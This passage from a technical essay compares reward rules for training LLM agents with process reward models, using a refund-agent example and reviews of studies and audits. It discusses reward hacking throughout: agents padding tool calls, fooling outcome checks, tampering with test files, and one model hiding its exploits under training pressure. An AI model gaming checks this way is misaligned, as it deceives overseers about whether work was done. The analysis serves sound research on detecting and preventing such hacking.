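GRPO removes much of this difference when every run passes. In a group with one run like F and three like A, F's advantage is −1.73 under the minimum, Clip and the gate, because all three methods rank F last. The gate penalizes exploration less only in groups where some runs fail. In a group with one A, one F and two D runs, the gate gives A an advantage of +1.01 and F +0.99, while the outcome reward plus the minimum gives them +1.35 and +0.58.

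A minimum makes more sense for mistakes the agent cannot undo. Suppose the second step had paid the wrong customer, and the agent had then paid the right one. The PRM might give that run the same four scores as F. A developer would want a large penalty for the wrong payment and almost none for the failed search, but no rule based only on the scores can distinguish the two. Taking the minimum only over actions that change something, such as payments and deletions, might work, but this is untested.

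### A gate that still ranks failures

Real search agents produce steps like the failed search in F. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their PRM is an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on about 2,000 scored runs. It gives each search turn a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent read the results correctly, wrote a good query and was right to search. Their method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), shifts each score by the outcome reward O:

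step reward = score + O − 1

In a successful run, the step reward equals the score. In a failed run, it equals the score minus 1, so it is never positive. The final answer earns O separately.

In one example, the agent had to find what the plants Echium and Oxydendrum have in common. It searched for their classification, and the search engine returned articles about other plants. The PRM scored this reasonable search 2 out of 6 and an exact repeat of it 0. In another run, the agent searched for the literal word "query". The PRM scored that search 1 out of 6, but the agent still answered correctly. PPR gives that useless search a reward of +0.17 because the run succeeded, and would have given it −0.83 if the answer had been wrong.

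PPR is therefore lenient toward failed searches in successful runs, and also toward unnecessary ones. In one example, the agent had to identify the suspended roller coaster that stood in front of another coaster, Drachen Fire. It found the answer with its first search, then searched again for the names in that result and got the same article. The PRM gave both searches full marks, so under PPR the second search would earn a reward of 1, as much as the correct answer.

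If every step counts as a scored turn, PPR gives the refund runs these total rewards:

| Run | Total under PPR |
|---|---|
| A, honest success | 4.0 |
| B, padded success | 18.4 |
| C, page reads, no refund | −2.0 |
| D, honest failure | −1.8 |
| E, fools the outcome check | 2.8 |
| F, corrected search | 3.5 |

C falls below D, and each further page read lowers its reward by another 0.1. Like a success gate, PPR blocks this farming in failed runs, but it also ranks failures against each other, which can favor giving up early. An agent that read one page and quit would earn −0.1, far more than D. On a task that the agent rarely solves, nearly every turn lowers its reward, so the shortest failures tend to earn the most. In successful runs, nothing limits the total reward, and B earns more than four times as much as A.

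The experiments gave the agent little room to exploit this, because Xu, Li and colleagues allowed at most two turns on simple questions and three on questions that require several facts. On the simple questions, the agent first searched more often and then settled on a single search. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent can take twenty or eighty steps.

Their ablation compares four ways of using the step scores, with average accuracy over three question sets:

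| Use of the step scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPR's shift | 49.1% |
| Total added to the outcome reward | 44.6% |
| Total rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 43.6% |
| Raw score paid at each turn | 38.4% |

Outcome-only training averaged 42.9% on the same three sets. The rescaled version is a loose cap, under which a failed run with perfect steps could tie with a successful run whose steps all scored 0. PPR beat the rescaled version by 5.5 points. This favours the gate, but PPR also penalises weak steps in failed runs, which a strict gate does not, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of that penalty.

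The scorer classified only 61.3% of steps correctly on a roughly balanced set of good and bad steps. As in *ReCode*, a weak scorer still helped when failed runs could not earn positive step reward. The choice of scorer still mattered. With three other models in the same role, a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 32.6% to 34.9% over seven question sets, compared with 37.6% for outcome-only training and 40.0% for PPR. This may be partly because general-purpose judges often failed to give a score in the required format.

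### Too many tool calls or too few

In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) added learned step scores to the reward with a small weight and did not gate them on whether the final answer was right. Their agents either searched Wikipedia, in up to five rounds per question, or solved mathematics problems by writing Python.

The scorer estimates whether a tool call was both necessary and well made. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the calls in 10,000 search runs to train it, and a call got a 1 only if it met both conditions. Removing either condition changed how a 3-billion-parameter search agent behaved:

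| What the scorer judged | Calls per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

When the scorer judged only quality, the agent made almost four searches per question on every dataset, easy or hard, and was less accurate than with outcome reward alone (32.8%). This resembles run B's padding, where each page read looks fine but most are unnecessary. A scorer that also judged necessity prevented most of this padding without a gate.

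The step-reward weight also mattered, because these agents trained with PPO, where it does not cancel as it can under GRPO. Accuracy was 34.9% at a weight of 0.05, 34.1% at 0.1 and 30.6% at 0.3. Five perfect calls can add 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 at those weights, and a correct answer earns 1. Step rewards could therefore exceed the outcome reward only at 0.3, the one weight that clearly hurt accuracy. This fits the condition for a cap, that every success must outrank every failure, but a few training runs cannot establish the rule.

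With GRPO, the agents learned to make fewer tool calls. Ma and colleagues first normalised all the tool-call scores in a group together. Later calls tend to score lower because earlier mistakes affect them. Suppose a group has equal numbers of first and third searches, with average scores of 0.8 and 0.4. A third search that scores 0.5 is above average for third searches but below the pooled average of 0.6, so training makes it less likely. The agent can avoid such penalties by searching less.

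The paper's solution was to compare each call only with calls at the same turn in the other runs. Calls rose from 2.36 to 2.72 per question, and accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. The paper describes the earlier behaviour as reward hacking, but it was mild, since the agent still made 87% as many calls as it did after the change.

Padding and stopping early have the same cause. When a trainer subtracts a baseline from each step score and sums the results, an extra call raises the run's credit if the call scores above the baseline and lowers the credit if it scores below. Whether an agent learns to pad or to stop early therefore depends partly on where the trainer sets the baseline.

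Comparing calls turn by turn also limits farming in failed runs. In a group with one run like C and three like D, C outscores the D runs at each of the first four turns and gains a normalised score of 1.73 each time. From the fifth turn on, there is no other run to compare C with, so its remaining sixteen page reads add nothing. With Ma and colleagues' GRPO weight of 0.01 and no discounting, C's first step has an advantage of about 0.07, compared with 1.73 for the whole run under ordinary GRPO. Training therefore favours C over D only slightly.

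The same small-weight rule raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points for the search agents and by 1.5 to 2.2 points for the Python agents, across two model sizes and two training algorithms. This is some evidence that a limited step reward works about as well for search as for mathematics. The rule also raised an F1 score from 39.7 to 43.3 on tasks that use several tools, such as library management and travel planning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they kept runs to a moderate length and did not solve the problem of scoring very long ones.

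The choice of training algorithm had a larger effect than the step scores. With outcome reward alone, the 3-billion-parameter search agent reached 32.8% accuracy with PPO and 42.3% with GRPO. PPR, which uses PPO, reached 37.5% with a model of the same size on the same seven question sets. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a developer who compares only published accuracies could easily mistake a gain from the algorithm for a gain from the reward rule.

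### Scoring the chance of success

Xi and colleagues redefine the step score as the agent's chance of eventual success after each step, which they call promise. They call the change in promise from one step to the next progress. Their learned PRM estimates promise, and its training also penalises errors in how that estimate changes between steps.

Such a scorer could score run F more fairly. A failed search that the agent can repeat barely lowers the chance of issuing the refund, so the search might score 0.7 instead of 0.1. The minimum would then no longer separate F sharply from A. But a needless page read barely lowers the chance of success either, so summing the scores would still reward C. Rewarding the change in the estimate, as potential-based shaping does, would avoid this. Xi and colleagues use these changes to train the scorer.

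Ma and colleagues' results give a reason for caution. They also trained a search agent with a scorer like Choudhury's, which labels a call by whether it can lead to a correct answer. That agent reached 31.9%, compared with 32.8% with outcome reward alone and 34.9% with a scorer that judged necessity and quality. A likely explanation is that Choudhury's kind of label does not penalise unnecessary searches. However, the comparison relies on Ma and colleagues' own version of Choudhury's method.

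Most of Xi and colleagues' evidence concerns choosing actions at test time. On WebShop, a simulated shop, a 3-billion-parameter agent proposed several actions at each step, and a scorer was used to select which to pursue. In the widest search, which kept eight candidates and expanded eight actions from each, the agent succeeded on 76.0% of tasks with their PRM, 57.0% with a scorer trained to predict the final outcome, and 54.5% with one that estimated step values alone. With either of the latter two scorers, the agent had succeeded on 59.0% of tasks in a narrower search. Xi and colleagues suggest that the decline in the wider search may be due to false positives or reward hacking.

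They also used the PRM in reinforcement learning with PPO on two games that don't involve the web, a grid-world game and a crafting game, each with up to 20 rounds. According to their training curves, the agent improved more steadily with the PRM than with the other scorers. They do not say in the main text whether they gated, capped or simply added the scores, so the experiment compares scorers but provides no evidence about those rules.

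Gadetsky and colleagues found that selection does not require the minimum step score, and the same is true for agents. Xi and colleagues rank an agent's complete runs by the score of the last step, which would give both A and F 0.9. Ma and colleagues multiply the step scores together, which would give A 0.30 and F 0.05. Both methods improved selection.

### Agents that are not allowed a second search

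*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer, later version of the trivia experiment by Zeng and colleagues. Two of the setups it compares use the same rewards and differ only in whether the agent receives them together at the end or turn by turn.

In the GRPO experiments, the agent earned 0.2 for a working search and up to 0.5 for finding the answer in the results, even if its final answer was wrong. The one-search limit capped these rewards at a total of 0.7, less than the 1 for an exact match.

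That limit also made run F impossible. The agent had instructions not to search again, even if the first search failed. The experiment shows that rewarding a search at the turn where it happens can help, but it can't show how a reward rule affects an agent's tendency to correct itself.

Wei and colleagues' method is hard to extend to longer runs. It compares several actions from the same point at every turn, so the number of runs multiplies with each turn. With the 21 samples used in the two-turn experiment, four turns would need 21³, or 9,261, runs per question. Every run in a group must also have the same number of turns, so a run can't include an extra search after a mistake.

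In other experiments they used PPO, which doesn't need such branching, and had a language model judge each turn. They report that this combination produced a more accurate search agent than any other method they compared. They added the judge's scores at each turn whether or not the agent succeeded.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a success gate, a cap and min-form credit on the same agent task. The four agent studies used step rewards as follows:

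| Study | Step scorer | Relation to the outcome reward | Longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Li and colleagues | Learned | No positive step reward in failures, no cap in successes | 3 turns |
| Ma and colleagues | Learned | Added, with a small weight | 5 search rounds |
| Wei and colleagues, GRPO | Fixed rules | Added | 2 turns |
| Xi and colleagues | Learned | Main text does not specify | 20 rounds |

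There is even less evidence from web and interface agents. iStar on WebShop and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* both add step scores to the outcome advantage without a strict gate. Gated Reward Accumulation has a gate, but its step rewards come from fixed rules. Yang and colleagues' single training run on React code is the closest test of min-form credit outside question answering, but there the model writes a program instead of acting step by step. Nobody seems to have tested min-form credit on an agent that can search, fail and try again.

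The case against min-form credit for agents is therefore based on arithmetic like that for run F, and its strength depends on how often an agent recovers from low-scoring steps. A developer can measure this before training by counting how many of the current agent's successful runs contain a very low score followed by a correction. Taking the minimum does little harm if most successes look like run A, but it will penalise much of what the agent does well if many look like run F.

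*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* observes that evaluation still centres on whether the whole run succeeds, so most agent studies would also miss padding. The number of tool calls in successful runs would reveal padding, and Ma and colleagues' quality-only scorer shows why that number is worth reporting.

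## When the outcome check is wrong

All the rules compared so far count a run as a success if it passes the outcome check, which is why run E ranks first under several of them despite its false pass. With averaged scores and w = 0.1, a success gate gives E the outcome reward plus the step reward, for a total of 1.09. Run A, which actually succeeds, gets 1.075.

### What a false pass earns

How much the agent gains by fooling the check depends on what it would have done otherwise. Suppose it would have failed honestly, as in run D. Writing s_E and s_D for the two runs' average step scores, the false pass raises its reward by:

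- 1 with the outcome reward alone;
- 1 + w × s_E with a gate;
- 1 + a × (s_E − s_D) with a capped additive reward.

The gate adds all of E's step reward to the gain, because D receives none under that rule. The cap adds only the difference between the two runs' step rewards. If E averages 0.9, D averages 0.55 and both weights are 0.1, the gain is 1 under the outcome reward, 1.09 under the gate and 1.035 under the cap. If the agent would otherwise have succeeded honestly, as in run A, it gains nothing under the outcome reward and 0.015 under either the gate or the cap.

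An exploit may not always work. Suppose one agent produces run A when it succeeds and run D when it fails, while a rival always tries to fool the check and averages 0.9 on its steps whether or not the check catches it. The table shows how often the rival has to fool the check to earn as much as the honest agent:

| Honest success rate | Outcome reward only | Gate, w = 0.1 | Cap, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
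| 80% | 80% | 78.9% | 78.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.9% | 6.7% |

The gate makes the exploit slightly more attractive at either success rate. On the hard task, the cap increases its appeal much more than the gate does, because the exploit keeps its step reward even when the check catches it.

With GRPO, in a group with one run like E and three like D, E's advantage is +1.73 under all three rules, so the gate reinforces the exploit no more than the outcome reward does. In a group with one run like E and three like A, the outcome reward gives every run an advantage of 0, while the gate and the cap both give E +1.73. Step scores therefore strengthen the exploit mainly on tasks the agent can already do honestly.

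Step rewards could also weaken the preference for the exploit in such a group. If the PRM gave E's second step 0.1 instead of 0.9, E's average would fall to 0.5 and its gated reward to 1.05, below A's. In a group with three A runs, E's advantage would then be −1.73. A PRM that scores the exploit low can therefore favour honest runs when the outcome reward is the same for both, but only in groups where some runs succeed honestly.

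### Repetitive answers that passed

An answer can match the key and still be bad to learn from. Cheng and colleagues found this in a separate run of PURE, their min-form method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on step and outcome rewards together, with the step rewards doubled, and tracked how often answers hit the length limit and how much text each answer repeated.

Up to step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training stayed stable. At step 361, the checker first marked long, highly repetitive answers as correct. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. The trainer made one update per step, so the collapse took at most five updates.

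Cheng and colleagues tried marking these answers as wrong, with an outcome reward of 0 instead of 1. This helped little, because their detector looked for long stretches of text that recur exactly, and the model learned to repeat itself in other ways. The PRM also missed the repetition, since its training data contained no examples of it.

PURE adds its two rewards, so a relabelled answer presumably lost its outcome reward but kept its doubled step reward. A gate would have removed both, but the repetition that the detector missed would still have earned both rewards.

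Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the passing labels, but the evidence comes from a single run and doesn't separate the effect of those labels from that of the step scores. If this run used their usual mix, only about six of the 64 problems in each batch carried an outcome reward, while all of them carried step rewards.

### How often checks accept wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured false passes on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote patches meant to pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran every passing patch and the reference fix on the same six to twelve inputs, and counted the task as hackable if at least one patch behaved differently from the fix.

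| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The first two attackers saw up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. An earlier version of the paper gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the tasks it counted, the attacker had written the reference fix. Stronger attackers have higher rates, so an audit with a weak attacker can understate what a capable agent will find.

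A task that accepts a wrong patch may still receive mostly correct ones. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a public training set whose developers had kept only runs that passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on an input that the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. With a second model reviewer, the plausible range was 6.4% to 10.5%. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled these cases. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were incorrect.

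The measured share of passing patches that are wrong depends heavily on how errors are confirmed. Rajan confirmed 0.9% of passing patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, as wrong, while a different audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound because a patch counted as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed.

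An agent can get a false pass without trying to cheat. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for the web framework Django that changed how one function formats text but left a second function expecting the old format. The tests checked only the first function, so the patch passed. Under a gate, that run would have received full step credit even though the fix was incomplete.

### From a false pass to a habit

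In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate errors to an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. When the checker made no errors, both models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

Random errors in the checker only slowed learning, but systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below what the model reached with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off rather than collapsing, because the model could begin with that word and still do the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text and invented the output, and accuracy collapsed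 to almost zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The outcome depended more on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it went together with correct answers. Rare behaviour that conflicted with the task tended to disappear.

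Egashira and colleagues used no step scores, but adding them behind a gate would probably change the plateaus. The PRM would still rank the runs after all of them pass, which could push the agent back toward correct work or toward padding, depending on the PRM.

Some models learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that the test passed anyway. The researchers separately checked whether the model had really solved the puzzle, but did not use the result in the reward.

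Only two of eight models learned to tamper when reinforcement learning came before any imitation training. The researchers then trained the others to imitate 15,599 passing solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were false passes. After the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a tampering rate of 96.3%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

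This is a risk for the warm starts that help agents on hard tasks, because developers usually use the same outcome check to choose which runs the agent imitates. The 6.9% of wrong fixes that Rajan found in training data is a larger share than 1.2%, but the two are not equivalent, because an agent that learns to tamper can use that trick on every puzzle, whereas an agent that learns from a half-finished patch mostly learns a mistake about one piece of code.

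*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares models trained on short Python problems with either the original tests or a stricter set. Rajan reports that their held-out accuracy differed by just 0.20 points. About half of the supposed false passes the researchers examined were actually wrong code, and the untrained model already made the same errors. Training in this study seems to have reinforced scattered mistakes without finding a general exploit. A developer therefore can't tell from the rate of false passes alone whether they will do much harm.

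### When the check rejects good work

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer back in two parts, one for each item, but the check looks for a single payment of the full amount. The agent has done the task, and its step rewards average 0.75, as in run A. A gate gives it 0 instead of 1.075, and a cap gives it only 0.075.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described tests that reject correct fixes in this way. The audit covered 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 had not solved consistently in OpenAI's 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if every task outside the audit is sound. A test that rejects correct work makes its task look hard and so more likely to enter the audit,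 so 59.4% is not a typical rate for coding tasks.

In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), one task was to make a setting accept a newer text format alongside an older one. Three patches did so, but all failed because a test required the program to convert the text internally, which the reference patch did but the issue had not specified.

False rejections did less harm than false passes in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. In the most extreme one, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Arunkumar and colleagues likewise found over-strict scores less damaging than over-generous ones. But in both cases the model could still find answers that the checker accepted. Egashira and colleagues note that a model learns nothing about a subject if the checker rejects every answer on that subject.

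A gate makes that case worse than a cap does, because it withholds the step rewards too. The trainer also can't distinguish such a task from one that is too hard. VeriGate would treat it as hard and keep training on PRM scores, with no success to correct them. OpenAI's audit suggests that a developer should inspect the tests of a persistently failed task before loosening the gate.

### Stricter tests and held-out tests

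The most direct remedy for false passes is to add tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests miss. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed.

Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and the reference fix itself failed 61.9% of them. Without a check against the reference fix, these tests would have replaced false passes with rejections of correct solutions.

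Having another model review the new tests did not solve this. Rajan ran the tests to check the reviewer's results. Of the tests it had classified as blocking an exploit, execution could decide 61, and the reviewer was wrong about 30 of those. It also marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A later version of the process, which ran every new test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

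Human repair takes more work and still leaves some tasks exploitable. An automated audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 387 of 731 coding tasks for engineers to revise. Rajan reports that the whole project repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes each. Afterwards, Sonnet 5.5 made two attempts to find exploits in each of 100 sampled tasks, one with only what an agent sees and one with the tests as well. It found exploits in 23 of them.

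A developer can also keep some tests out of the reward and use them only to measure success. If the rewarded pass rate rises while the held-out rate falls, the agent has probably learned to fool the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a formal reason for collecting this extra information. The data a trainer normally sees, including the reward, are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the check accepts. The paper uses separate audits of some answers to correct the reward, and in its experiments this reduced these errors and raised the share of correct answers.

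Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the perfect checker at intervals. Using it every ten steps mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The models often kept the behavior that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct work. If an agent's perfect checker is a human review or a slow set of tests, using it on half of all steps could cost more than the rest of training.

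### Auditing before and during training

Audits before training can be cheap. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model calls. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled sixteen answers per problem from the untrained model and measured how often the original tests accepted wrong ones. These rates predicted fairly well which problems would later reward false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applied the same idea to mathematics answers, tool calls and small programs, comparing a faulty checker with a strict one on many generated outputs. It found that the false passes form patterns that a simple search can exploit.

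An audit with the untrained model can miss behavior that the agent learns during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large agent training run whose developers audited the environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Some environments had leaked answers to the agent, and others had broken tasks. The developers found such faults by auditing the agents' runs throughout training.

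### Letting a step score veto a pass

A step scorer can see things that a final check cannot, such as an agent editing the test file. A veto uses this by multiplying the gated reward by V, which is 0 if the scorer flags any step as cheating and 1 otherwise:

R = O × V × (1 + w × S)

The ordinary step score is a poor basis for the veto V. Vetoing any run with a step below 0.3 would not change the reward for run E, because both its steps score 0.9. It would remove all reward from run F, the honest refund with one failed search, because F's lowest step score is 0.1. The veto needs a scorer designed specifically to detect cheating.

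Khalifa and colleagues tested a partial veto on puzzles where every false pass requires tampering, which a program can detect by comparing files. When tampering was detected, they subtracted 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for passing. All three penalties reduced tampering to below 20% while real success kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. Removing false passes from the imitation data worked better still, with tampering near zero and real success at about 78%. Instructions not to tamper also suppressed tampering, but real success fell to zero with the stricter wording.

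After a partial penalty, a false pass still earns more reward than a failure. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so in a group with one false pass and three failures, the false pass gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty is 0.25 or 0.75. Only a full veto removes this advantage. The partial penalty works in groups that also contain a real success, which may be why it was enough on these puzzles.

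A learned veto would make more mistakes than a file comparison. If 69 of 1,000 passing runs were wrong, a veto that catches 80% of wrong runs but also flags 10% of good ones would correctly reject 55 runs and wrongly reject 93. If half of the passing runs were wrong, the same veto would correctly reject 400 and wrongly reject 50. The veto is therefore more useful against an exploit that has spread than against occasional errors. Agents can also learn to evade it. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model under stronger training pressure learned to hide its exploits and kept using them.

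For the refund agent, a second program that compares the order database with the payment provider's records would be more reliable than a learned veto. E's refund would be missing from those records, so the gate would remove both of E's rewards. The capped additive reward would still give E 0.09 for its steps. If payments take a day to appear in the records, though, the trainer would have to wait for them or reject real refunds too.
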